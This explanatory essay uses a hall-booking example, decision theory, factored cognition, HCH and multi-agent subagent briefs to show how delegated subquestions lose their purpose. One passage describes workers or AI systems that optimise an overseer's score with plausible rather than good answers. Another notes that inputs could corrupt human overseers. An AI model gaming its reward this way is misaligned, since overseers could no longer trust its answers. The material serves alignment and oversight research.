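# Loss of purpose and success criteria when subquestions are delegated

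## How a correct answer to a subquestion can be useless

People and AI systems often deal with a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, which they ask only because the larger question depends on the answers, and handing these to other people or models. The answerer often sees little besides the subquestion, and so doesn't know its purpose (what the asker will use the answer for) or its success criteria (the conditions an answer must meet to serve that purpose). As a result, an answer can be true and still be useless to the asker.

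An organiser is deciding whether to book a hall for a seated dinner for 200 guests and delegates one subquestion to an assistant, "Does the hall hold 200 people?" The assistant finds that the hall's capacity is 200 people standing and replies "yes". The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether 200 people can sit down to eat there, which is what the organiser needed to know. It may be worse than no reply if the organiser then stops looking.

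The two capacities differ greatly because the number of people a room holds depends on what they do in it. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety, in *Occupant loads for assembly buildings*, allows 7 square feet of net floor area for each standing person and 15 for each person at a table. A hall that takes exactly 200 standing guests therefore has 1,400 square feet of usable floor, enough for 93 diners. Two hundred diners would need 3,000 square feet. Replacing "hold" with "seat" would not have fixed the question, because Minnesota allows the same 7 square feet for a chair in a room without tables. The assistant could still say yes because 200 chairs would fit in rows.

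Callington Town Council's *Facilities & Room Hire* page, for example, gives the town hall a standing capacity of 225, but only 180 in theatre rows, 120 at round tables and 112 at oblong ones. An organiser who booked it for a dinner on a truthful "yes" would be at least 80 places short. The same careless question would do no harm in Lancaster, where Lancaster City Council's *Room & Venue Hire* page lists the Ashton Hall at 1,000 standing and 250 dining, so "yes" is correct for both. The organiser cannot tell from the reply whether the hall seats enough diners. They also cannot reliably convert one figure into the other, since the ratio of standing guests to diners is about two to one at Callington and four to one in Lancaster.

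### Factored cognition and the question tree

The hall is a small example of factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by combining small pieces of work from contributors who do not see the whole. AI safety researchers have studied it under that name since at least 2018, and Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made it the centre of its work. Ought wanted contributors to work mostly without context, meaning anything they could see besides the subquestion itself.

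Ought's *Factored Cognition* page introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer has 15 minutes to answer a question. They can answer harder questions if they are given up to 100 assistants, who are just as capable and motivated and also have 15 minutes each, but work so fast that their answers come back at once. If every assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own, 10,100 assistants support the original questioner and can put in about 2,500 hours of thinking between them, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes. Ought asked what such a structure could achieve as it grew, and which tasks it would still be unable to do.

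*Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk Andreas Stuhlmüller gave for Ought, describes a system in which people answer a question by delegating subquestions. Each question goes to one person in a separate workspace, who can reply, make notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. The questions form a tree with the original question at the root, and the answers pass back up. Each workspace has a budget that its occupant can divide among subquestions, which limits how large the tree can grow. The only information that enters a workspace from outside is its question and the answers to any subquestions, so someone working three levels down cannot see the original question.

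The organiser's problem has this structure. The root question is "Should we book the hall for the dinner?", and its subquestions might be "Does the hall hold 200 people?", "Is it free that evening?" and "Can we afford the hire charge?" Each gets a true answer of "yes". The organiser, who unlike the answerer knows about the dinner, assumes the first answer is about the dinner, since nothing in it suggests otherwise, and signs the booking form.

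Ought deliberately limited what its contributors knew, mainly because of a problem with supervision. Supervisors ordinarily judge work by its result, but this fails when the worker knows much more than the supervisor. In *Training ML Systems to Answer Open-Ended Questions*, Stuhlmüller describes a client who hires experts who care only about getting the highest score from the client. The score represents a human expert's pay or a machine learning system's reward signal in training. If the client cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one, the experts have no incentive to give the good one. Overseers of AI systems more capable than themselves would be in the client's position.

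If the work is divided, an overseer who cannot judge a long analysis may still be able to judge one step of it, and a second overseer can judge the next. Nobody has to be able to do the entire task, or even know what it is. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* (2022) contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the separate steps of reasoning, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only final results. It treats factored cognition as a prerequisite for making the reasoning of large language models explicit, so that people can supervise it more easily.

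Small contexts also provide training data. Ought wanted machine learning systems to learn how people deliberate, and the only concrete way it knew to get suitable data was to record people thinking by means of explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model could imitate those actions, many copies of the model could work together as a stronger system, and a new model could then learn from that system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed this cycle as Iterated Distillation and Amplification. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the intended products as trusted assistants that add to people's capacity for evaluation and oversight. Stuhlmüller liked that any bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps that humans had endorsed. He called this far from a guarantee but a much better starting point.

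Because each workspace has a different person, working for only a short time, nobody can build up unrecorded understanding as the job goes on, including an understanding of what the job is for. The answerer knows the purpose only if the asker writes it into the question. In Stuhlmüller's examples, the questions and answers were a sentence or two long. He thought this brevity made automation easier and ruled out one class of security vulnerabilities, but he suspected that the right amount of text was at least slightly larger. He left the matter to experiments with people, some of which Ought later ran.

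Developers of AI agents have since adopted a similar arrangement, mostly for efficiency. One AI model, the orchestrator, divides a task and gives each part to a subagent, a model that starts with a fresh context. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal with a request for the release years of five books. A single agent that runs all five searches collects the results in one growing context, which takes more computation to process and can make the model less accurate. With five subagents, each reads only the results of its own search.

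The drawback is that somebody has to write down whatever the subagent should know. The AI company Anthropic's developer documentation explains that a subagent gets some standing material, such as a project file and descriptions of its tools, but none of the orchestrator's conversation or earlier results. The orchestrator can pass these on only through its prompt. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on the design of personal AI agents, reports that the orchestrator usually receives the subagent's result without the reasoning behind it. A subagent working on the hall might well have read the words "standing capacity" before answering "yes", and the orchestrator would never see them.

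### Facts, purpose and success criteria

The usual advice is to give the answerer more context. Context can mean at least three different things, and an asker can supply any one of them without the other two. Anthropic's *Be clear and direct*, a guide to writing instructions for its Claude models, lists two of them as separate kinds of useful information: what the results will be used for, and the end goal, or what successful completion looks like.

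Facts are the easiest context to send with a subquestion. The organiser could attach the floor plan, the fire certificate and a table of capacities for every layout. Stuhlmüller's system does this with pointers, references that can attach an entire book to a one-line question. The assistant would then have every number that a good answer requires. But "yes" would still be a correct answer to "Does the hall hold 200 people?" based on the standing capacity, and nothing in the attachments would show that the dining capacity is the one that matters.

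Suppose the organiser leaves the documents out and adds "It's for a dinner." This helps, because a sensible assistant will now think of tables, but it does not settle what would count as enough room. The dinner might be a standing buffet. There might be dancing afterwards, for which Minnesota counts another 7 square feet per dancer, and at Callington the choice between round and oblong tables alone changes the total by eight places. The remark also gives no information about the hall, so even an assistant who knows everything about the evening has to guess without the seating plan.

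With success criteria, the organiser can get a usable number without mentioning the dinner: "Reply with the number of people the hall seats at round tables, according to its owner." Much practical advice on subagents emphasises criteria more than purpose. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's list of what each subagent needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. An orchestrator could supply all four without describing the larger task. But an assistant given only criteria can't notice what they omit. An assistant counting places at round tables has no reason to mention that Callington's kitchen has crockery and cutlery for up to 120 people, but would probably do so if told about a dinner for 200.

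A purpose can be lost in this way even when no word changes meaning between steps and no answerers working in parallel contradict each other. The loss is therefore a separate problem from those two better-known failures.

### The dilemma

The natural remedy is a brief, the text that an asker sends with a subquestion to explain the task, its purpose or its success criteria. For the hall, one sentence would be nearly enough: "We want to seat 200 people for dinner at round tables." Few hard questions are so easy to explain. The reasons behind a subquestion deep in a tree may include the root question, the choices that led to this branch, what other answerers have found, and what the asker plans to do with each possible reply.

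Explaining all of this takes time, and every answerer has to read the explanation. In Ought's thought experiment, a brief that took five minutes to read would use a third of each assistant's time, or about 840 hours across the 10,100 of them. Anyone checking whether a step served its purpose would also have to read the brief, which reduces the advantage of letting people check steps without knowing the whole problem. If the explanations are detailed enough, every contributor has to read the entire problem.

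An asker who delegates a subquestion without context therefore risks getting a true but useless answer, but explaining the context in full may take as much effort as doing the whole task without dividing it.

Designers of AI agents face this problem too. *SemaClaw* describes orchestrators' use of ordinary language to instruct subagents as both a strength and a risk. The instructions are flexible and people can read them, but their accuracy depends on how well the orchestrator writes, and they have no fixed fields that a program could check. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends separate contexts especially when the subtask is well defined and has clear criteria for what to extract. Its example is a subagent that reads a customer's full order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This is sound advice when the asker knows the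 criteria in advance, but it is less useful to an organiser who has never hired a hall and asks only for its capacity, unaware that the question is ambiguous because owners publish one figure for standing and another for dining.

There are four competing views on how much of the purpose an asker should pass on with a subquestion. The first is that a well-written subquestion can contain everything the answerer needs, so "How many people can the hall seat at round tables?" needs no mention of the dinner. The second is that the asker does better to state the purpose than to specify the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (2026) comes close to this view in advising readers to "give the reason, not only the request". The third is that no brief will anticipate enough, so the answerer needs the full history of the task or at least the chance to ask questions. Stuhlmüller left that last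 option open in 2018 when he suggested adding an action for clarifying questions. The fourth is that an answerer may be better off not knowing the purpose, because it can bias the reply. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a language model answer subquestions in separate contexts, without access to biasing details in the original question. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* likewise recommends a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion when the user wants an unbiased analysis.

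## What makes a true answer useful to the person who asked

The four views all assume that some true answers are more useful to the asker than others. Decision theory can quantify the difference. In *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, Robert van Rooy (2003) argues that people ask questions because the answers help them decide what to do. How useful an answer is therefore depends on the decision the asker faces, which a subquestion on its own doesn't state.

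### The value of an answer

Van Rooy starts from a common view in linguistics that a question's meaning is the set of its complete answers. These answers divide up the ways the world might be, so that each possibility falls under exactly one answer. "Can 200 people sit down to dinner in the hall?" divides the possibilities in two, while "How many people can sit down to dinner in the hall?" divides them more finely, with a separate answer for each number.

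Nothing in this division makes one answer more useful than another, so van Rooy adds the asker's decision problem. It consists of the actions the asker is considering, the payoff of each action in each possible situation, and the probability that the asker gives to each situation. To find an action's expected payoff, multiply its payoff in each situation by the probability of that situation and add up the results. Someone who has to choose at once should take the action with the highest expected payoff. Someone who hears an answer first should revise the probabilities and then choose in the same way. The value of the answer is the improvement:

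value of an answer = expected payoff of the best action after it − expected payoff of the best action before it

Suppose the organiser thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the hall can seat 200 people for dinner. Booking it is worth +10 if it can and −20 if it can't, because guests would arrive to find too few places. Another venue is worth 0 either way. Booking the hall without asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the organiser's best choice is the other venue.

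If the organiser learns that the hall seats 200, they book it and get 10, so this answer is worth 10. If they learn that it doesn't, they go to the other venue, as they would have anyway, so the answer is worth 0. The organiser can't know in advance which answer will come, so the value of asking for the seated capacity is the average of the two, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The standing capacity doesn't help this organiser decide. If the assistant reports that 200 people can stand in the hall, and the organiser still thinks there is a 0.5 chance of seating them, the other venue remains the best choice. The standing figure may be some evidence that the hall is big, but booking it becomes the better choice only if the chance of seating 200 rises above two in three.

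| What the organiser hears | Actual chance of seating 200 | What they do | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | Use the other venue | 0 |
| "200 people can stand" | 0.5 | Use the other venue | 0 |
| "200 people can sit" | 1 | Book the hall | 10 |
| "200 people cannot sit" | 0 | Use the other venue | 0 |
| "Yes", meaning standing, which they take to mean seated | 0.5 | Book the hall | −5 |

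In the last row, the organiser believes they have secured a payoff of 10. The chance of seating everyone is still 0.5, so they should expect to lose 5, which is worse than if they had never asked. This is consistent with a result that van Rooy takes from statistics, that the average value of asking a question is never negative if asking is free. The result assumes that the asker revises the probabilities according to what the answer means, but the organiser has revised them according to the answer to a different question.

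An answer can have a negative value even when nobody misreads it. Suppose the organiser initially thought there was a 0.8 chance that the hall was big enough. Booking would then have an expected payoff of 4, and learning that the hall was too small would reduce the best available payoff to 0. By the formula above, that answer is worth −4, although it saved the organiser from losing 20. Van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, uses a different measure, which compares the best action after the answer with what the asker would otherwise have done. On this measure, the bad news is worth 20 and good news is worth nothing because it leaves the plan unchanged. Both measures average 4 in this example (0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20), and van Rooy notes that their averages always agree, so someone deciding which subquestion to ask can use either.

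### One place or the full list

The asker's purpose can also determine how complete an answer should be. A tourist who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" wants the name of one shop. Moyer and Syrett (2019), in *(Non-)exhaustivity in embedded questions*, point out that an economist studying the local newspaper market could ask the same question and would need to know every shop. Linguists call the tourist's question a mention-some question and the economist's a mention-all question.

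Van Rooy shows why one shop is enough for the tourist. Suppose that newspapers may be on sale only in the north of the city, only in the south, or in both, and that the three cases are equally likely. Walking to a part of the city that sells them has a utility of 2, and walking to the wrong part has a utility of 0. A tourist who sets off without asking has an expected utility of 4/3. Hearing either one place that sells newspapers or a full list raises this to 2, so each answer is worth 2/3. Van Rooy counts the single place as the better answer because it takes less effort to say and understand.

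A full list is worth more than a single case when the best action depends on which combination of cases is true. In Van Rooy's other example, "Who is sick?", the asker must choose among three actions, and the best one depends on whether only the first of two people is sick, only the second, or both. The complete answer is worth 2 on average. If the answerer names just one sick person, the average is 1 or 2, depending on whom they name when both are sick. An asker who can't predict this should value the incomplete answer at 1.5. Van Rooy proves that under ordinary conditions naming one case is never worth more than giving the full list. He argues that people understand a question as mention-some when the two are worth the same.

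Benz, in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, likewise concludes that a partial answer can be as appropriate as an exhaustive one. He models the exchange as a decision that two people make in turn, and assumes that they want exactly the same outcome. Moyer and Syrett found some evidence that ordinary speakers share the theorists' intuitions. They ran two experiments on sentences such as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", which can mean that she knows one place or that she knows them all. The second experiment varied the situation in which someone had asked the question, and the asker's goals influenced how complete an answer people required.

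How precise an answer should be also depends on why the person asked. Van Rooy repeats an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg in which Jill, asked whether she knows where she is, replies "Helsinki". That answer satisfies a flight attendant when Jill is stepping off a plane, but it would worry a taxi driver who has just let her out in the middle of the city.

An assistant given only the subquestion may do too much or too little. "Which halls in the county can seat 200 people for dinner?" could come from an organiser who needs one hall or from a council compiling a directory. The assistant could waste an afternoon phoning every hall for the organiser, or send the council a single name when it needs a full list.

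### How much of the purpose has to travel

Van Rooy writes about conversation, where he can often assume that the answerer has a fair idea of what the asker is deciding. Delegated subquestions often go to people and models without that knowledge. The following argument, which van Rooy does not make, extends his account to these cases.

An asker could try to avoid the problem by requesting every fact that might matter. The statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem in 1953 that supports this approach. If the answer to one question always settles a second question too, the first is worth at least as much as the second for every possible decision. A complete table of the hall's capacities is therefore at least as useful as any one figure from it, whatever the event. The theorem does not account for the work of collecting and reading the information. It also assumes that the asker can use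 the table correctly, including knowing which row applies.

The theorem also works in reverse. If neither of two questions has an answer that determines the other's, each answer is more useful than the other for at least one decision. A hall's standing capacity doesn't determine its dining capacity, or vice versa, because the ratio between them varies from hall to hall. The standing figure is more useful for planning a drinks reception, and the dining figure for planning a dinner. An answerer who may send only one figure needs to know something about the event to choose the more useful one.

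However, the answerer needs to know only as much about the purpose as affects which answer is best. The organisers of a wedding, a retirement party and an awards evening may all need to know how many people can sit at round tables. If so, an answerer who doesn't know which event is planned will still send the right figure. Adding "seated" to the original subquestion raises the value of asking from 0 to 5, or from −5 to 5 for an organiser who would have misread the reply. Adding "for my sister's wedding" as well doesn't raise it further.

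How much detail is needed depends on the subject as well as the purpose. "Seated" is enough if a venue's owner publishes one capacity figure for standing and one for dining. It isn't enough at Callington, which has separate figures for theatre rows and for each shape of table.

In practice, this favours asking a precise subquestion over describing the whole task, if the asker knows which distinctions matter. An organiser who doesn't know which distinctions matter for halls can still mention the dinner and let the assistant work out which figure to send.

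The argument also covers only the decision as the asker already sees it, because Van Rooy's formula compares actions the asker is considering in situations to which the asker has given a probability. A warning about Callington's limited crockery could lead the organiser to hire plates, which was not among the original options. Van Rooy also notes that a statement can settle a decision without addressing the question, though he leaves such cases aside. If the hall is closing for repairs in the month of the dinner, its seating capacity no longer matters, but the assistant can't recognise this without the date of the dinner.

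### Whether answerers infer the purpose for themselves

Even the word "seated" would be unnecessary if answerers could work out the purpose from the question. Van Rooy expects them to do this to some extent, because a question's wording is evidence about what the asker is trying to decide.

In five telephone experiments reported in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, by the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979), a caller rang 950 merchants in the San Francisco area, asked each a short question that they would expect to deal with, and wrote down the reply. One question was "Do you close before seven tonight?", to which "yes" or "no" is a complete answer. Of the 30 shops asked this, only 13% gave just that answer. Another 57% added their closing time and 27% gave the closing time alone, so 84% told the caller the closing time although she had not literally asked for it. When she asked 100 liquor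 merchants whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5 or $6, 77 told her the price.

Clark then had the caller say something about her purpose. Before asking whether the whiskey cost more than $5, she told 50 liquor merchants "I want to buy some bourbon" and another 50 "I've got $5 to spend". A caller with only $5 mainly needs a yes or no. Of the merchants who gave usable replies, 50% said yes or no after the first remark and 67% after the second, some of them adding the price. Clark calls the difference significant but not large. About two-thirds stated the price in both groups, so knowing her budget made merchants more likely to answer the literal question but no less likely to volunteer the price.

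In the last experiment, the caller asked 200 restaurants about credit cards, and small changes in her wording had large effects on the replies. Clark reasoned that someone with a single card would ask about it by name, while someone who asked "Do you accept credit cards?" probably had several. The replies fitted this reasoning. Of the 52 restaurateurs who accepted the card she named, only 2 went on to list others, although all of them took other cards. When she asked about "credit cards" in general, 54% of those who accepted any told her which ones, and 89% did so when she asked about "any kinds of credit cards".

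The restaurateurs also seem to have considered what a bare "yes" would lead the caller to believe. "Yes, we accept credit cards" suggests that a restaurant takes all the major ones. Across the two general questions, every restaurateur who accepted just one kind of card named it, whereas only 60% of those who accepted all five kinds said so. The assistant in the hall example failed to take this precaution. A hall manager might well have taken it, presumably because they had dealt with organisers who wanted to know about dinners.

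Clark's merchants had that kind of experience. They knew why people telephone shops, and there were few plausible reasons for each question. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, studied people without it. They asked 162 online participants to imagine scenes such as a bar that serves only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, where a customer asks "Do you have iced tea?" The participants typed whatever reply they liked. About 52% offered only the best substitute, here iced coffee, 18% offered a similar but less suitable item such as soda, and almost nobody offered only the Chardonnay. Another 20% suggested no alternative, and 10% listed all the options.

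These replies could reflect a simple association between iced tea and iced coffee, without any thought about what the customer wanted. The second study, with 130 participants, separated the two explanations by giving the same question different purposes. In one scene from *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* (Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins), someone asks "Do you have a blanket?" and the available items are a sleeping bag, bubble wrap, a pillow and a carpet. Some participants read that the asker was having friends to sleep over, and others that she had to pack a large mirror for transport. The sleeping bag was the best substitute for the sleepover and the bubble wrap for the mirror. Across 12 such pairs, participants changed what they offered to suit the purpose, which is good evidence that people use a purpose when they have one. The question alone can convey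 little, since someone who saw only "Do you have a blanket?" would have had no reason to think of bubble wrap.

*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what the answerers might be doing. It uses van Rooy's decision problem but treats the asker's problem as unknown. The model estimates how likely someone with each possible goal would be to ask the question. A customer who wanted iced coffee would probably have asked for it, so a question about iced tea suggests a wish for iced tea or something close to it. The model then scores replies by how much they would help with the likely goals, minus a penalty for each item mentioned.

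The model's measure of usefulness came from people who rated how satisfactory each item would be for someone who wanted a different one. According to Linglib, a software library that documents the model, the best substitute scored 57 out of 100, a similar item 36 and an unrelated one 24. With those ratings, the model predicted that 62% of replies would offer the best substitute, 22% would offer nothing and 14% would offer the similar item. Participants in the first study replied in similar proportions, except that they gave complete lists in 10% of replies, while the model predicted under 1%. Some people apparently prefer to let the asker choose, even when they could make a good guess.

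A model can predict people's answers without describing how they arrive at them. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) therefore asked 50 people to explain why it was reasonable to offer the best substitute. Of the explanations, 43% referred to the asker's goals or preferences and another 20% to features that mattered for those goals, such as a drink being iced and free of alcohol. Only 21% cited general similarity. The researchers call this mild support for their model, which seems fair, since the participants were justifying an answer somebody else had given them.

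Language models were much worse at this when Tsvilodub and colleagues tested them in 2023. In the scenes with two purposes, GPT-3 listed every available item in 42% of its replies, compared with 3% for people, and offered only the best item in 6%, compared with 33% for people. Giving it a single worked example that spelled out the reasoning raised the share of replies with only the best item to 45% and reduced complete lists to 9%. GPT-3 could evidently use the purpose, but not reliably without an example.

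In a 2025 paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues made inferring the asker's goal a separate step. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, suggested what the asker might want, rated how useful each available item would be for each of those goals, and proposed replies. A conventional program combined the results. The two versions that best matched human answers in the first study's scenes both had the model suggest goals. GPT-4o-mini also judged usefulness well by itself. When Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins gave it the instructions that people had received for rating substitutes, its ratings accounted for 92% of the variation in the human ratings for one set of scenes and 87% for the other.

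The 2023 failures therefore don't show a lasting limit of language models, and current models are far more capable than either of these models. But every scene specified where the question was asked and what was available, and the asker's goal was either stated or easy to guess. A subagent that receives "Does the hall hold 200 people?" in a fresh context gets none of this information, so a model could do well in these studies and still fail on delegated queries.

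## The view that a subquestion can carry everything the answerer needs

One view is that purpose gets lost because askers write poor questions, and that the remedy is to write better ones. On this view, if an answerer cannot tell from "Does the hall hold 200 people?" that the hall is for a dinner, the question is at fault.

### Copies who see only the question

Paul Christiano described an extreme version of this arrangement in 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine himself. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as the most precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, though he admitted it had many problems. The assistants in Ought's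 thought experiment form a finite version of HCH.

Each copy of Hugh receives only a question, but it already has Hugh's vocabulary, general knowledge and values. It lacks only what Hugh has learned or decided since starting on the problem, so that is all Hugh has to write down. The definition also puts no limit on what a question may contain, so Hugh can mention the dinner if the copy needs to know about it. One of Ought's early command-line programs had a "reflect" command that gave users a pointer to their current workspace, which they could presumably attach to a subquestion.

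Many subquestions need no explanation. In Stuhlmüller's easiest example, someone multiplying two large numbers hands out several smaller multiplications, and the people who do them do not need to know why. Christiano tried to show that even recognising a picture could work like this, in a game that William Saunders (2018) describes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image contains. One might say that it is a cat because it has pointy ears, and support this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of people could classify images by following such claims in reverse. Whoever checked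 the pixel would not need to know that the question was about a cat. But the debaters, unlike contributors to a tree, could see the whole image when they chose which pixels to argue about.

An asker who finds it hard to compose a good question can delegate that too. Stuhlmüller thought this was in some ways the most important use of his system. The asker first asks "What approach should we take?" and then asks another person to carry out the suggested approach. The more effort goes into choosing the approach, the more it can improve on the asker's first idea. The organiser could ask someone in the trade, "What should I find out before I book a hall for a dinner for 200?", and get back a list of questions about tables, crockery and closing dates. The person who writes the questions then needs to know the purpose, but the people who answer them don't. In HCH, however, the person writing the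 questions would be another Hugh, who would have more time to think about the problem but no more experience of hiring halls than the first.

Stuhlmüller also pointed out that people in linked workspaces can in principle carry out any algorithm, so if they fail to solve a problem, it is because they could not devise the right steps in short sessions. He was unsure whether people could always devise them. His hardest case was an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has built up concepts by solving dozens of easier exercises, and Stuhlmüller did not know how people with 15 minutes each could put that understanding into their questions.

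### How long a question can be

A question's length limits how much it can hold, and Saunders found two very different limits in Christiano's writing. In high-bandwidth oversight, the person at each step has between 15 minutes and a day to handle a request in ordinary language, and can read as much of the material as time permits. In low-bandwidth oversight, the person may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the question and any answers that come back, but the person can pass other material along without reading it.

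Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders converts these figures to about 10 and 38 words of typical English. The question "How many people can the hall seat at round tables?" has ten words, so it would just fit within the safer limit, with no room left to mention the dinner.

The limit is this severe for security reasons. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt the person who reads them, and that person could then corrupt others. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, designers could hope to verify that none of them corrupts the person. But they could also record the person's response to every input and use the resulting table in place of the person. Saunders concludes that we should not expect low-bandwidth oversight to do anything that a large collection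 of such tables could not. People often rely on knowledge that they can apply only when they see the whole task, and this system could not use that knowledge. For example, Christiano accepted that it would translate sentences less well than a human translator, and suggested that it could learn to use translators' work safely instead.

Saunders gives an example of how short, clear subquestions can lose the purpose of the original question. Someone splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Whoever answers the second will look for the action that scores highest on a description of the user's values. Because the description will be only approximate, the user could hate that action, and the second question gives the answerer no reason to check.

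The case for self-contained subquestions is therefore strongest when questions can be long, whereas Christiano's security argument favours very short ones. Saunders believed that Christiano's approach depended on short questions, which made him more nervous about it. He still thought experiments with longer questions were worthwhile, because if people could solve hard problems that way, they might later manage to break each long step into short ones.

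### Anthropic's four-part brief

Developers of AI agents do not usually impose such limits, and their experience shows what longer questions can achieve. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that plans research for a user and sends parts of it to subagents. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* recounts that in early versions the orchestrator could send an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that one subagent once looked into the shortage of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's searches about supply in 2025. Every subagent had interpreted the instruction reasonably, but the first may well have returned accurate facts about the wrong shortage, much as the organiser's assistant reported the wrong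 capacity.

Anthropic responded by having the orchestrator write longer briefs, using the four-part list that Willison quotes. A UT Austin course slide applies the format to a web page that links to an out-of-date schedule. The objective is to find the cause, and the output is that cause, the line of code that proves it, and one minimal fix. The subagent may search two folders, must not redesign the software that builds the site, and should stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

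The hall subquestion could look like this in the same format:

| Part | Brief for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out how many people the hall can seat for a meal at round tables. |
| Output | One number, the layout it applies to and where it came from. If the owner publishes only a standing capacity, report that there is no seated figure. |
| Tools and sources | The owner's hire page first, then a phone call to the hall. Ignore wedding directories. |
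| Boundaries | Do not check prices or look at other halls. Stop once the owner has given a figure, or after 15 minutes. |

An assistant with this brief could not reply "yes" based on the standing capacity. At Callington they would report 120, and the organiser would know at once that the hall was too small. The brief leaves out how many guests are coming and when. It is also 78 words long, about twice the length Christiano considered probably unsafe.

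Anthropic's own prompt for the orchestrator adds relevant background, key questions and suggested starting points to the four parts of every brief, according to the summary on the wiki page *Anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*. The background could well include the purpose, if the orchestrator treats it as relevant.

With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tests. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. This task suits self-contained subquestions, because "Who sits on this company's board?" has the same answer whatever the reason for asking. The overall result is weaker evidence that the briefs contained everything the subagents needed, because the subagents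 may have succeeded mainly by reading more between them than one agent could. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens the agents used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

Anthropic has since advised developers to split work only where they can isolate the context. Separate subagents can research market trends in Asia and in Europe, because neither needs to know what the other finds. Developers should not give the planning, writing and testing of one software feature to three subagents, because the tester would not know why the programmer made particular choices. Running existing tests and reporting the results is better suited to delegation, since the subagent needs clear success criteria but not the history of the work. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, takes a compatible view, arguing from a single incident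 that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. This is advice about which subquestions to delegate, and it does not assume that good wording can make every subquestion self-contained.

### What the asker does not know to mention

Filling in the four parts would not have helped an organiser who did not know that a hall's capacity depends on the layout. They might have written "Find out whether the hall holds 200 people" as the objective, asked for a yes or no as the output, and received the same useless answer as before.

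John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader version of this objection in 2022, in what he called an uncharitable rant. His example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what they want but knows little about law, and their lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a contract expert would usually write a much better contract than the two could together. He had seen product designers and software engineers struggle in the same way. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, yet he sees no good general solution. The owner cannot simply write a better brief, because deciding which facts about the business to include takes some of the lawyer's knowledge.

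An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described teams of about ten people who designed complex devices and had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding of the task overlapped heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and the best solution to a problem with a programmable chip was to recognise that everyone had slightly misunderstood the users' requirements. Someone given only a self-contained question about the laser or the chip would have been unlikely to find either solution. The boundaries in the hall brief could do similar harm, because an assistant told not to look at other halls would have no reason to mention that the one next door was larger and cheaper.

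Several people replied that Wentworth had relied too much on ordinary organisations. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, argued that economists attribute most of the inefficiencies in firms and markets to conflicting interests among the people in them. Copies of Hugh all want the same thing and can spend unlimited effort on coordination, so the comparison may not hold. Dai was still sceptical of HCH for other reasons.

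Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. In his view, people with the same aims still have to find out what others need and what they would have to give up. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could take any risk for a dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and most of the negotiation stopped.

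The example supports Wentworth, because shared goals had not been enough. It also partly supports the view he was attacking, since each housemate could learn everything they needed to know about the others' preferences from a price. But the housemates could set that price only because they already knew that infection was the risk that mattered. The organiser lacks that kind of knowledge until someone mentions layouts.

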